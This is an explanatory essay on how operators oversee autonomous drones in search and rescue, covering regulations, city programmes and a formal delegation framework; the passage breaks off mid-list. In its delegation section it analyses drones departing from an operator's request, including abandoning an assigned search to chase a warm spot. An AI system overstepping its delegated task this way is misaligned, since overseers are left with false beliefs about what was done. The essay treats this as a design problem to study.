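# Human oversight of autonomous drones in search and rescue: what verifiable interaction requires

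## How emergency services use drones and what the operator does

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Police forces, fire services and rescue teams use small ones to look at places that people on the ground cannot see or cannot reach in time. A typical drone has four rotors and flies for about half an hour on one battery. It carries an ordinary camera, often a loudspeaker, and usually a thermal camera, which shows warm things against a cooler background. The operator is the person who tasks or supervises the drone. Until recently, operators mostly steered by hand, using two sticks and a screen. Increasingly, the operator names a place or a task and software flies the drone. This makes it less clear what the operator controls and how anyone else could check.

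### The aircraft, its control station and its link

The operator works from a control station, which may be a handset with a screen or a desk in a police command centre. A radio link carries commands to the aircraft and returns video, position and battery level. In American usage, set out in eCFR's *§ 107.3 Definitions* (2016), the aircraft, station and link together make up an unmanned aircraft system (UAS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines the system as the aircraft and its control unit, and defines the link separately. European law also calls the legally responsible body, such as a fire department, the "UAS operator". "Operating organisation" is a clearer name for that body, since in ordinary speech an operator is a person.

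The link between pilot and drone can fail, for instance when the drone is behind a ridge, and the drone can then follow only the instructions already on board. A common one is return-to-home, in which the drone flies back to its launch point at a height the pilot chose before take-off.

A pilot flies within visual line of sight when they can see the aircraft with their own eyes, continuously and well enough to steer it clear of other aircraft, people and obstacles. Any other flight, including one the pilot watches only through the drone's camera, is beyond visual line of sight. The police in Tucson, Arizona, do both. Some officers carry drones in their cars, and the pilots of these drones have to stand at the scene and watch them fly, according to KGUN's *TPD may send drones first while officers are still on the way*. The city's newer drones take off from fixed docks while their pilots sit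 in a command centre.

### Searches, fires and floods

In Norway, Red Cross volunteers took part in nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025, and volunteers like them now fly drones in almost every search and rescue operation in the country, according to *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026). Crews also use drones to help people after finding them. In June 2026, a county rescue team in Colorado searched for two lost hikers near Bear Mountain on foot, with all-terrain vehicles and with a drone, and the county added a helicopter. The drone crew found the hikers first, established that neither was hurt and flew in supplies while the ground teams made their way up (CBS News, *Rescue crews find hikers lost near Bear Mountain in Colorado*). The team's drones can carry water, food, radios and defibrillators. They also have a loudspeaker, but it works only one way, so the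 crew can reassure a hiker but cannot hear the reply through it (Melito, *Drones become critical rescue tool as Douglas County crews face busy season*).

At a fire, a drone helps most at the start and at the end. Tucson's fire chief, Sharon McDonough, said in KGUN's *Tucson tests drones for public safety* that crews have trouble seeing the top of a burning building, and that firefighters die when they fall through the roof. A view from above lets the chief order everyone off the roof. After the main fire has passed, the Rural Fire Service in New South Wales uses drones with thermal cameras to find patches that are still hot, according to the Parkes Champion Post's *AI-powered drones enhancing response to bushfires*.

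During a flood, a drone can inspect riverbanks that boats and ground teams cannot reach because of rapids and undergrowth. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) still listed swift-water search as something to try. Cree reported in *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* that swift-water rescues now qualify for a drone in Tucson.

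### Who takes part in one flight

Ray and colleagues reviewed 114 incidents at which the Boulder Emergency Squad, a non-profit rescue team in Colorado, flew drones between April 2016 and December 2021. The incidents were searches, evidence collection, police tactical operations, wildland fires and building fires. The review is a good historical baseline, but it covers one team in one county flying one manufacturer's aircraft, and the reviewers drew partly on their own experience as first responders, so it is a poor guide to how emergency services in general use drones.

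In the squad's scheme, the pilot in command holds the licence and flies the aircraft. A visual observer may stand nearby to keep the aircraft in sight, and a scribe may record take-off and landing times and battery levels. A data specialist watches the video. These people report to a flight controller, who works out how many aircraft a job needs and when one should relieve another so that batteries can charge. The flight controller takes assignments from an air group supervisor, who plans the flying for the whole incident, obtains permission to use the airspace and looks after the safety of every aircraft involved, including helicopters. The incident commander sets objectives and priorities for everyone on the ground and in the air.

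Every crew needs a pilot to fly the drone, an image observer to look at the pictures and a mission commander to decide what the flight is for, though one person can fill several of these roles. The visual observer under American law has a different job: watching the aircraft and the sky around it, which doesn't require seeing the video. The squad wanted a separate image observer because a pilot struggles to scan a screen while flying a drone low over rough ground a long way off.

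The squad's drones could search an area automatically in a "lawnmower" pattern of parallel strips, but crews rarely used this feature. Setting up the pattern took too long, and the ground was seldom uniform. A missing person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than lying in the field beside it, so the ditch needs a slower, closer search. In the mountains, the software could not keep adjusting the drone's height to the slope. Crews often used automatic flight at crime scenes and accident sites, where the job is to photograph everything evenly, but never at wildland fires.

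Tasks also changed mid-flight. In August 2020 the squad was using a drone to watch over a single firefighter at a remote spot fire when crews reported another lightning strike. The drone left, found the smoke and supplied coordinates to the incident commander. Later it hovered as a beacon to show arriving firefighters the best way in.

Three months later, on the evening of 6 November 2020, the squad set out to find a missing and possibly suicidal hiker in the mountains near Boulder. A park ranger found the hiker's shoe on top of South Boulder Peak, 3.9 kilometres from the trailhead. The drone was too bulky to carry up narrow trails, so the crew drove it to a launch point with a clear view of the peak. From about 600 metres away, the thermal camera could not resolve detail in the cliffs. A software limit then stopped the drone roughly 500 metres above its launch point, 130 metres below the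 peak. With bad weather approaching, the crew gave up flying, and the hiker died.

### Drones that leave from rooftops

In a "drone as first responder" programme, the drone sits in a charging dock, usually on a roof, until a pilot launches it to get a camera to an emergency call before the first vehicle arrives. Chula Vista, California, started its programme in 2018 and has flown more than 25,000 missions, according to Fernández in *Called 911?*. The model spread quickly in 2026, including outside the United States. The Calgary Police Service (2026) began a 90-day trial with two drones on 10 September.

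Dallas police launched their drone programme on 20 May 2026. On the first operational flight, the next day, a drone helped officers get a man off Interstate 45 (DroneXL, 2026). Eight Skydio drones are stationed on fire station roofs, each covering a two-mile radius. Officers in the police crime centre monitor emergency calls, choose the ones that seem worth a flight, and radio what they see to patrol cars. They send drones to nearly every vehicle collision within range. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* puts the total at 2,083 missions, about 27 a day, which implies some eleven weeks of flying, all between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m.

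A waiver from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the Dallas pilots fly drones out of sight, up to two miles away and 200 feet high, according to CBS News' *Dallas police launch drone program that can respond to 911 calls*. A later account by Police1 says the drones observe from 200 or 400 feet, a difference that would matter to a helicopter crew. The permission may have changed over the summer, or one of the figures may be wrong.

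Tucson's programme is newer and much smaller. The police and fire departments announced it on 30 November 2026 as a one-year pilot with two drones that Skydio has lent for free, one on each side of the city. In June the plan was for four sites with two docks each, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Drones could help Tucson police boost emergency response times*. Certified police and fire pilots fly the drones to structure and brush fires, serious crashes, missing-person searches, welfare checks and other calls. The police chief, Monica Prieto, expects a drone to arrive within two to three minutes and to beat ground units 91% of the time. According to KJZZ's *Tucson launches drone program to assist police and fire departments* (2026), the predicted average of about 2.23 minutes comes from a model built on calls from 2025, and the city will not have its own evidence until it has examined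 the first six months of flights. Anyone can look up the flights on a public website.

In a two-month trial in Fort Worth, also in Texas, a drone went to 162 emergency calls, arriving in 112 seconds on average. It arrived first at 76 of them and made it unnecessary to send officers to 11, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities*. These figures measure speed and saved journeys, but not whether the person in trouble fared any better, which is harder to count. In St. Louis in November 2026, drones checked the places where a missing boy was known to go, and an officer on the ground found him. Fernández reported that the police credited the drones with freeing officers to look elsewhere. That is plausible, but an arrival time would not measure that benefit.

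### Steering, giving a task and judging the pictures

A pilot flying a drone manually has to steer the aircraft, set its task by deciding where it should go and why, and judge what the camera shows, all at once. Software has advanced much further on some of these jobs than on others.

Steering is now largely automatic in the city programmes. For the launch of the Dallas programme, a drone took off by itself from a fire station and flew nearly a mile and a half to police headquarters (Government Technology, *Dallas Drone as First Responder Program Takes to the Skies*). Orlando's drones fly straight to an incident by GPS coordinates while certified operators watch the video (FOX 35 Orlando, *Orlando police launch drone program to speed emergency response*). In Fresno, California, the drones can lock onto a vehicle, and a pilot with the right training can run several at a time (Fenley, *Calif.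 PD unveils new DFR unit*).

The Dallas flights would not count as "autonomous operations" under European law, although press reports often call such flights autonomous. The law reserves that term for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, and a pilot in Dallas can change the drone's height or turn its camera at any moment. One pilot lowered the drone far enough to look through a window when officers asked. Flying straight over a city is also easier than searching along a cliff, so success in Dallas is little evidence of how well a drone would steer on a mountain.

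People still assign most drone tasks. In Dallas, the pilots choose which calls get a drone and, except for collisions, rely on experience and intuition. Sergeant Yancy Graves, who runs the programme, says that pilots "don't make decisions" and only supply information, which is true of decisions about what patrol officers do on arrival. Some dispatch decisions are becoming automatic. Tom's Hardware reported that Flock sells docks that connect to a city's emergency systems, which can send a drone in response to an emergency call, a licence-plate match or a gunshot alert.

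Even then, the task is only to go somewhere and look. Planning a whole search requires deciding which ground to cover first, how to split it between aircraft, and when to break off. Researchers have algorithms for parts of this, but nothing reported from Dallas, Tucson or Orlando comes close to it. One reason, according to Ray and colleagues in 2022, is that a route planner can find the best path only after somebody has turned everything relevant about the incident into numbers, which a crew in the middle of an emergency has no time to do. They thought an algorithm for tracking the growth of wildfires was promising, but it could not account for the wider context or the constraints an operator would want to impose.

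Image analysis has advanced fastest since then. The Boulder reviewers did not trust computer vision to find people, but suggested using it to draw the operator's attention to odd colours, shapes or heat. Rescue services now use it in much that way. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that in July 2025 software searched drone images of Monviso, a mountain in Italy, for a hiker who had been missing for nearly a year, and flagged a few red pixels. The crew flew back to check and found the hiker's helmet.

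In June 2026 the fire and rescue service of New South Wales also used a drone to search Kosciuszko National Park at night for two lost hikers. Software on the drone scanned live thermal images and alerted human operators when it detected a person, vehicle or animal, according to Al Jazeera's *شاهد.. طائرة ذكاء اصطناعي تنقذ رجلين ضلا في جبال أستراليا خلال ساعات*. The thermal camera then zoomed in to confirm the find. The hikers had helped by waving a red light from a phone. The drone located them about 500 metres off the trail, less than five hours after they were reported missing, according to Omni's *Vilsna vandrare räddades med AI-driven drönare*.

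Both cases are successes, which are more likely to be reported, so they don't show how often the same software misses a person who is there. An alert that turns out to be a rock wastes a few minutes, but a missed person may die because the commander will probably send the teams somewhere else. Neither service let software declare a slope empty, which would require much stronger evidence than a few successful finds.

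### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification and the system serve the people and the purpose they are meant for. The height limit that kept the drone below the top of South Boulder Peak illustrates both.

To verify the limit, an engineer tells the drone to keep climbing and checks whether it stops at 500 metres above the launch point. The test should cover different launch sites and both weak and strong radio links. As far as anyone can tell, the Boulder drone would have passed the test.

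To validate the drone for mountain rescue, a team takes it to a mountain and checks whether the crew can search the places where a hiker might be. On that night the crew could not, because the peak was above the drone's altitude limit, even though nothing had malfunctioned. Conversely, a drone with a faulty limit might have flown high enough to show the crew the summit, but it would have endangered any helicopter pilot relying on that limit.

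### A walker missing on a mountain

Suppose a walker is missing on a mountain. One operator has two drones, and a separate observer watches the images from both. A rescue helicopter may arrive while the drones are in the air.

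## Why operator control needs a principled basis

Nobody can steer two drones by hand at once, so if the operator in the mountain search controls both, it must be by some other means. A research group at Linköping University in Sweden worked on this problem with emergencies in mind, such as people lost in the wilderness or at sea, earthquakes, floods and forest fires. In *Research with Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), Doherty, Kvarnström and colleagues predicted that the practical use and acceptance of drones would soon have to rest on a "verifiable, principled and well-defined" basis for interaction between operators and autonomous systems.

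The terms "well-defined", "principled" and "verifiable" are not defined separately. On a natural reading, the basis for operator control is well-defined if the operator and the software attach the same meaning to every instruction. It is principled if a few general rules cover every instruction, so the operator doesn't have to learn the quirks of each feature. It is verifiable if a third party can check whether the drone kept to the operator's instructions.

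The group stated this claim more than argued for it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. As drones do more for themselves, operators assign tasks instead of steering.
2. One person will supervise several drones.
3. Control then depends on the operator and the drone agreeing on what the operator asked for and what the drone may do.
4. Nobody can check an informal agreement.
5. Authorities and the public will accept only what someone can show them.

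In practice, the forecasts about tasks and numbers have largely proved correct since 2010, at least in cities. The claims about checking and acceptance are too strong as stated.

### From steering to tasks

In Dallas and Orlando, software already does most of the steering. In its proposal for Part 108, a rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight, the FAA reasoned that the pilot's role will keep shrinking as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). One reason is that a drone has no responsible person aboard who could take over.

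Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, describes the operator's new job as managing the mission, which includes talking to officers on the ground, studying the images, and looking for evidence that a suspect has thrown away. He rates Skydio's software for following a person or vehicle as only about as good as a novice or intermediate pilot, according to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*.

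The evidence from searches is weaker because the Boulder crews flew most of theirs by hand. Even so, Ray and colleagues note that the aircraft could take control from the pilot when the battery was critically low. Even a pilot who flies an entire search by hand therefore leaves that decision to the software, and needs to know in advance what it will do.

### One person, several drones

The case for giving one person several drones is mostly about staffing. At a conference in August 2026, Skydio's Bry said that a network with 15 docks might conceivably have 15 operators, that staffing 44 would be far more difficult, and that 168 drones with an operator each would take "a gymnasium full of people flying drones". Bry was illustrating a point, not reporting a staffing study, and Skydio sells the software that would make most of those operators unnecessary.

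The illustration also overstates the problem, because a drone sitting in its dock doesn't need a pilot. The eight drones in Dallas flew about 27 missions a day over ten hours. Even if every mission used a full half-hour battery, only one or two drones would be in the air at a time on average. At the same rate, a fleet of 168 would average about 28 in the air and need about that many pilots, plus more for busy hours. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, makes a similar calculation in Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. Each of its drones can fly up to eight hours a day, so a pilot with permission to fly six at once can cover at least 18.

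Still, 28 pilots is a lot for one police department. Cincinnati's police were about 140 officers short when they began looking at drones, and they took officers off patrol to operate them. By March 2026 they had 25 drones. According to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, the department says that 21% of the time an officer no longer had to attend the call, so the drones save some of the officer time they take up.

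Regulators have started to allow one pilot to fly several drones at once. In March 2026 Skydio announced that 12 more public safety agencies had FAA approval to do this with up to four drones (DroneXL, 2026). The pilot sees every aircraft on one map, can take manual control of any of them with a click, and can order them all to pause, descend or return if a helicopter comes in low. By August, according to Bry, more than 100 agencies had both permission and the necessary software, though not all were running large fleets.

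FAA official John Meehan said the agency typically approves no more than about four drones per pilot, depending on the automation, the mission and what a person can manage. According to Zoldi, in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, applicants must show that going from one aircraft to three doesn't raise the chance of a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground. They must also show that the operator still knows what is going on as the workload rises.

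None of this transfers easily to mountain searches. The March approvals cover flights at or below 200 feet or close to a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. In Boulder, a single drone often needed several people, which the reviewers took as a warning to anyone planning to use swarms in emergencies. An operator searching a cliff with four drones would also have to examine four thermal images, a task that someone supervising four drones on their way to traffic collisions doesn't have. Two drones with a separate observer, as in the missing walker example, is a more realistic goal.

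### What the operator and the drone have to agree on

Suppose the operator tells one drone to search a gully. It flies up the middle once at a height of 60 metres and reports that it has finished, but the operator also wanted it to look under the overhangs. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the incident commander now believes the gully is empty and sends the ground team somewhere else.

An operator who hands over the task must also decide beforehand what the drone may do, or accept whatever the programmers chose. Can it descend behind the ridge, where the radio link will probably drop? Can it leave the gully to look at a warm spot on the next slope? If the battery runs low with a third of the ground uncovered, will it report which third? A pilot flying by hand settles these questions as they come up.

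The Linköping group proposes putting the answers into the task. An operator can leave the drone a lot of freedom by giving it only a goal and a few constraints, or little freedom by giving it a fixed sequence of actions and many constraints. The drone should use only as much autonomy as the task requires and shouldn't exceed the operator's limit unless the operator agrees. It can also make requests, such as asking a person for help.

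Being able to step in is not enough on its own. Dallas pilots have real control because they can take over at any moment, but taking over only works if the operator notices that something is wrong, and a drone searching the gully badly looks much like one searching it well. While the operator flies one drone by hand, the other keeps acting on its existing instructions. If the link fails, the operator can't step in at all.

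Operators also find it harder to take over when they rarely practice. The FAA's framework on aircraft automation says that pilots' proficiency depends on how often they do a task, and that poor understanding of a system's design can make a loss of proficiency worse. As automation improves, operators will have less practice at doing its work and will depend more on what they set up with it in advance.

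### What an informal agreement leaves unchecked

Taken literally, premise 4 is false, because crews check informal agreements all the time. A pilot repeats an instruction back to the supervisor, and after the flight anyone can compare the radio recording with the drone's track. But crews can't establish before take-off that the drone will comply in every situation it might meet, because nobody has defined compliance precisely. Software also can't raise an alarm in flight when the drone breaks a condition that nobody has expressed in measurable terms. For example, "keep well clear of the helicopter" is good advice to a pilot, but software can't check it without a specified distance.

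Tucson's public assurances about its drones in December 2026 show the difference between a promise that can be checked against a record and one that also needs a definition. According to KJZZ, city officials say that the cameras will face upward while a drone travels and turn to the scene when it arrives, and that the drones won't conduct general surveillance. A record of the drone's position and camera angle would show whether the city kept the promise about the camera. The promise about surveillance is harder to check until the city defines "general surveillance". If a drone films a busy park on its way back from a welfare check, a supporter and a critic could look at the same record and reasonably disagree about whether that counts.

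The FAA has had a similar problem with the term "drone as first responder". In *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), its guidance on public safety waivers, the agency complains that the phrase usually means sending a drone "some (undefined) distance at some (undefined) altitude in order to do something (undefined)". Applicants therefore have to check their plans against specific flight rules and ask for relief from the ones a drone can't meet.

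A precise agreement makes checking possible, but someone still has to check, and the agreement may be a bad one. Doherty, Heintz and Landén wrote in *A Delegation-Based Collaborative Robotic Framework* (2011) that tying their formal definitions to the software guarantees that the system is faithful to the specification. "Guarantees" seems too strong, because programmers have to make the tie and can make mistakes. The paper also treats a drone's ability to complete a task as something the drone can only believe, since events may prevent it. Even a system that is faithful to a precise specification can fail people, as the height limit at South Boulder Peak did.

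### What authorities and the public have accepted

The Linköping claim has predicted acceptance poorly. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 American public safety agencies held FAA waivers by February 2026. Most needed only a checklist, an application form and supporting documents, and none needed a formal account of how their operators and drones interact.

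The public has not mainly been asking for one either. Berkeley, California, turned down a $2 million package from the surveillance company Flock that included drones, and Bridgeport, Connecticut, rejected a $500,000 lease for two drones. In Middletown, Connecticut, the mayor declined to sign a contract even though the city had approved a trial. Tom's Hardware reports that the usual reasons were privacy and fear that federal authorities could get the data without a warrant. Proof of who can see the footage might have helped if people trusted whoever supplied it, but proof that the drones fly where their operators send them would not have helped much.

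So premise 5 is better read as a claim about what authorities and the public should accept. The way regulators treat harder cases gives some support to that reading. The FAA approves one pilot with one drone through an expedited process but requires a specific demonstration before it allows several drones. Outsiders still can't easily judge the result, because Skydio's March announcement didn't include the conditions of the individual waivers.

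### What the rules ask of the human in December 2026

American police and fire departments that fly drones beyond the operator's sight mostly do so under waivers from Part 91, the general flight rules, which assume a pilot on board who can see other aircraft. About 87% of applicants use the type of waiver that keeps drones low or close to obstacles, typically up to 200 feet. The rest have equipment that detects other aircraft and can usually fly up to 400 feet. These may be the two heights given in accounts of the Dallas programme.

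The waiver lasts 48 months and by default covers one pilot with one drone. It sets no fixed limit on the distance between them, whereas the older tactical waivers kept the drone within 1,500 feet of the pilot, according to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*. The pilot remains responsible for avoiding other aircraft however far away the drone is. The FAA encourages agencies to use visual observers but doesn't require them. Agencies must report incidents, and the FAA can ask for flight records, but regular reports aren't required. Volunteer search and rescue teams typically don't qualify and have to seek a similar waiver under Part 107, the rule for small drones.

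Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case permission with a standing framework, but it isn't in force. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review. As proposed, it would require organisations running higher-risk operations to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when needed. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot's certificate, and the agency would still judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

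Organisations would also have to record each flight's purpose, path and altitudes and the names of the people assigned to it. These records would help an investigator establish where the drone went and who was responsible. The FAA's list of required records doesn't include the instructions the drone received, which an investigator would need to determine whether the drone failed to follow them or was given bad ones.

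In the European Union, most flights beyond visual line of sight require the operating organisation to assess the risk and obtain an authorisation. The organisation usually uses the specific operations risk assessment (SORA) to rate the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft. The combined ratings give one of six levels, which determines the safety objectives. Some objectives cover the crew's training and fitness, and one covers whether the control station is likely to confuse or exhaust them. The EU drone regulation of 2019 also requires the remote pilot to break off a flight that endangers others. For flights in which no pilot can intervene, the organisation must assign the pilot's duties under its own procedures.

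EU aviation law leaves a large gap, however, because it exempts police, firefighting and search and rescue flights under a state's control unless that state opts in. What a fire service must do therefore depends on the country. The United Kingdom kept the European drone regulation when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority has used a British edition of the risk assessment since April 2025. The demands on the remote pilot are much the same as in the EU.

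Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal definition of oversight. Developers of high-risk AI must design it so that the person in charge can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 14 hardly applies to the drone itself, because the Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, and the Commission only has to take these requirements into account when it writes future aviation rules. But AI that classifies emergency calls or prioritizes the dispatch of police, firefighters or medical aid is high-risk under the Act. Software that chooses which emergency gets the drone would therefore probably have to meet Article 14, while software that flies the drone there would not. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

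These rules all require competent people who can step in, but none requires the operator and the drone to share an exact statement of the task.

### Training, human coordination and time

That may be appropriate. Crews already make human action reliable through training and procedures. In *How an aviation mindset can strengthen drone as first responder programs*, Jason Damman, an airline pilot who also advises agencies on drone programmes, recommends much more of both: written criteria for when to fly, checklists for normal and abnormal flights, training in how crews communicate, a process for reporting near misses, and regular practice for failures such as a lost link. Airlines became very safe this way without a formal theory of delegation.

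Damman complains that departments are expanding faster than they are building any of this. FLYING's *COA Loophole*, an opinion piece, makes the harsher complaint that agencies can exempt their pilots from the ordinary drone licence and give them minimal training of their own. Even if every crew trained like an airline's, procedures would tell the operator what to do when the link drops, but the drone's software would still determine what the drone does. Training works between people partly because a colleague who hears "search the gully" knows what a search is for. The drone doesn't, so someone has to write down that purpose. Training and a precise agreement cover different parts of the same job, and a service with money for only one should probably start with training.

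The Boulder reviewers advise researchers to focus less on highly sophisticated autonomy, which they expect to be brittle, and more on automating basic piloting and simple perception, while people keep coordinating the operation. Day, writing for Autonomy Global, similarly thinks Part 108 suits preplanned automated missions much better than emergencies that people direct as they unfold. Part 108's permits and vetting could also be too expensive for small agencies.

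This is a good argument against handing a whole search to software, but a weak one against stating precisely what the software has been told to do, since a drone with one narrow task and tight limits fits the Linköping scheme well. The reviewers' advice does count against any scheme that is awkward to use. They want pilots to convey their intentions intuitively in any kind of incident, and a formal language could easily make that harder.

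Specifying the task also takes time. Fort Worth's drones responded in less than two minutes on average, so an extra half-minute would lengthen the response by more than a quarter. For someone who isn't breathing, that delay could matter more than any gain in clarity.

A rescue service can do most of the work of instructing its drones before a search begins. It can decide in advance how high they may fly, what they do when the link fails and how they make way for a helicopter, so the operator only has to choose a place and a kind of search. FAA staff similarly advise setting up an account and learning the process for emergency airspace permissions before a fire starts. A mountain search can last for hours, and taking a minute to clarify what "search the gully" means delays it much less than sending the ground team to the wrong slope.

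It is less clear whether an operator could do it in a minute. The Linköping group had two autonomous helicopters scan an area together and produce a map of injured people, with positions and photographs, and tested delivering supplies to them in simulation. That shows that software can carry out a shared task of this kind, but not that a tired crew could specify one quickly in the dark. Boulder's crews rarely used the lawnmower pattern in searches, even though it is far simpler to set up. If a checkable task takes longer to prepare than the flight seems worth, crews will keep flying by hand.

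## Delegation as an agreement between operator and drone

An operator delegates a task by handing it, with its constraints, to another agent that accepts responsibility for it. An agent is anything that can take on a task, so the operator and the drone are both agents. When the operator in the mountain search delegates the gully to a drone, the drone's software must determine whether the drone can search it within the stated limits, and the drone must refuse the task if it can't. When a pilot flies by hand, the aircraft doesn't accept or refuse tasks in this way.

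### Castelfranchi and Falcone's informal theory

The Linköping group built on the work of Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers in Rome who studied cooperation among people and software. Their paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* starts from a very broad definition in which A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan, even if B doesn't know. An incident commander delegates in this sense by leaving a car park unwatched because a warden walks through it every hour, although the warden has promised nothing and may go home early. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation.

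Strict delegation adds a request and an acceptance. Afterwards, both parties believe that B is committed to A to do the task, and that A does not intend to do it too. The Linköping version has no counterpart to the second belief. This is unfortunate because an operator who takes manual control of the second drone for a quick look in the gully could fly it into the path of the first drone coming out.

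The operator delegates an action together with its result, and can specify it completely or leave much of it open. "Fly through these eight points at 40 metres and take a picture at each" is closed delegation, because the drone only has to execute it. "Find out whether anyone is in the gully" is open, because the drone's software has to choose the route. A task can also leave open whether to act at all. If the operator says "drop the radio if the walker needs it", the software has to judge whether the walker needs it.

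Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that some openness in a delegated task is unavoidable, because the delegator often lacks the local, current knowledge that the plan depends on. Even the eight-point route leaves the drone to correct for gusts. The problem of adjustable autonomy is how open the operator should leave a task. The drawback of openness is that the better a contractor is at solving problems, the less likely it is to do exactly what the delegator expected.

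They also classify the ways a contractor can depart from a request. Suppose the operator asks for one pass up the gully at 40 metres. A drone that makes the pass and stops gives literal help. If it also searches the next slope, it gives overhelp. In critical help, it covers the ground the operator wanted but changes the plan, perhaps by flying lower along the walls. In hyper-critical help, it abandons the gully and flies to a warm spot on the next slope, because the operator's deeper interest is finding the walker. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) also considers contractors that do less than the client asked.

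All of these mismatches can happen without any misunderstanding. The drone that leaves for the warm spot may save the walker's life, but the commander may then wrongly believe that someone has searched the gully.

### Remote control, commands and playbooks

Under remote control, the pilot decides each movement and the aircraft either makes it or doesn't. The aircraft has nothing to accept, and there is no record of what the movements were for.

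A command is harder to distinguish from delegation. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, treat both as speech acts, which are utterances that perform an action, such as promising, instead of describing something. On their account, a delegator relies on another agent's action, communicates this, and grants the agent a permission it did not have before. The delegator must also have the authority to grant that permission. For example, a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car also gives the mechanic permission to work on it.

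Longin and Nguyen also count some orders as delegation. When a company president sends an employee to a press meeting, the employee acquires an obligation and cannot refuse. The Linköping definition is narrower because the contractor may always refuse. That seems right for drones, since a drone with too little charge can't complete a task even if ordered to, and the operator is better off with a refusal before take-off than finding out mid-flight.

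However, some instructions should remain commands. If a helicopter comes in low and the operator tells both drones to descend, they should do so immediately, without working out proposals first.

The Linköping conditions also do not cover authority. Doherty and colleagues mentioned in 2010 that a delegation succeeds only under further assumptions, such as a relation of authority or trust between the two agents. Without that assumption, a volunteer from another team who picked up the wrong tablet could meet every formal condition for sending the drone away.

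The "playbook" is the approach most similar to Linköping's. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes its design for unmanned combat aircraft. At the time, a drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it in flight. The design is modelled on team sports, where a quarterback names a play and the other players know what to do. A ground-attack play, for example, consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out, with an optional step for suppressing defences. The operator can call the play by name or specify parts of it in detail, and planning software checks whether it is feasible and fills in the rest.

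Miller and colleagues reasonably call this delegation. Their operator can state goals, partial plans and constraints, just as the Linköping operator can, and can vary how much authority the automation gets. But in the playbook, a planner works out the operator's instruction and passes the result to the vehicles to carry out. In the Linköping scheme, a particular drone has to accept each part of the task and then counts as committed to it. A drone in that scheme can also delegate to the operator.

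A rescue service could combine the two approaches by writing the instructions it prepares before a search as plays, such as "search gully", and having the drones take on the chosen play by formal delegation.

### The conditions for S-Delegate

Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013), in *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, define delegation as a speech act, S-Delegate(A, B, τ), in which A is the delegator, B is the contractor and τ is the task. The task has three parts, τ = ⟨α, φ, constraints⟩. For the gully, they might be:

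- α, the plan: fly up the middle, then back along each wall.
- φ, the goal: the camera has covered all the ground in the gully, including under the overhangs.
- The constraints: finish by 21:30, stay within 60 metres of the ground and land with a fifth of the battery left.

In closed delegation, the drone must follow α as given. In open delegation, α may be empty at first, and the drone supplies its own plan, which the delegator has to accept as a workable substitute.

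Four preconditions must hold for the speech act to succeed:

1. Goal(A, φ). The delegator has φ as a goal.
2. Bel(A, Can(B, τ)). The delegator believes that the contractor can do the task.
3. Bel(A, Dependent(A, B, τ)). The delegator believes that it depends on the contractor for the task.
4. Bel(B, Can(B, τ)). The contractor believes that it can do the task.

"Bel" stands for belief, which can be false. A drone's beliefs are the data in its memory and whatever its software computes from them, so the word implies no inner life. "Can" covers both ability and opportunity. A drone with a thermal camera has the ability to search at night, but it lacks the opportunity if it has to be somewhere else.

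In this logic, an agent that can do a task also believes that it can. So if the operator believes the drone can search the gully, the operator also believes that the drone believes it can. However, an agent may believe it can do a task when it can't.

The 2010 version lacked the fourth condition, so an operator's mistaken belief was enough to satisfy the preconditions, even if the drone's own software could have ruled the task out. Doherty and colleagues included the condition in 2011. With it, the speech act works as a "handshake", the term Doherty, Heintz and Landén use in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*.

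The implementation can satisfy dependence, the oddest of the four, by having the delegating agent try to give the task to itself first, so that it depends on another agent only if that fails. An operator could fly up the gully by hand, and so would not strictly depend on the drone for that task. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this by requiring that A prefer to get the task done through B, which they take to mean that A believes it depends on B for either the task itself or a broader goal that includes it. The operator needs the drone for the broader goal of searching the gully and the east slope at the same time.

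If the speech act succeeds, six postconditions hold:

1. Goal(B, φ) and Bel(B, Goal(B, φ)). The contractor has φ as its goal and is aware of this.
2. Committed(B, τ). The contractor is committed to performing the task.
3. Bel(B, Goal(A, φ)). The contractor believes that φ is the delegator's goal.
4. Can(B, τ). The contractor can do the task. It follows that it believes so and, since it has the goal, that it intends to do the task.
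5. Intend(A, do(B, ⟨α, constraints⟩)). The delegator intends the contractor to carry out the plan within the constraints.
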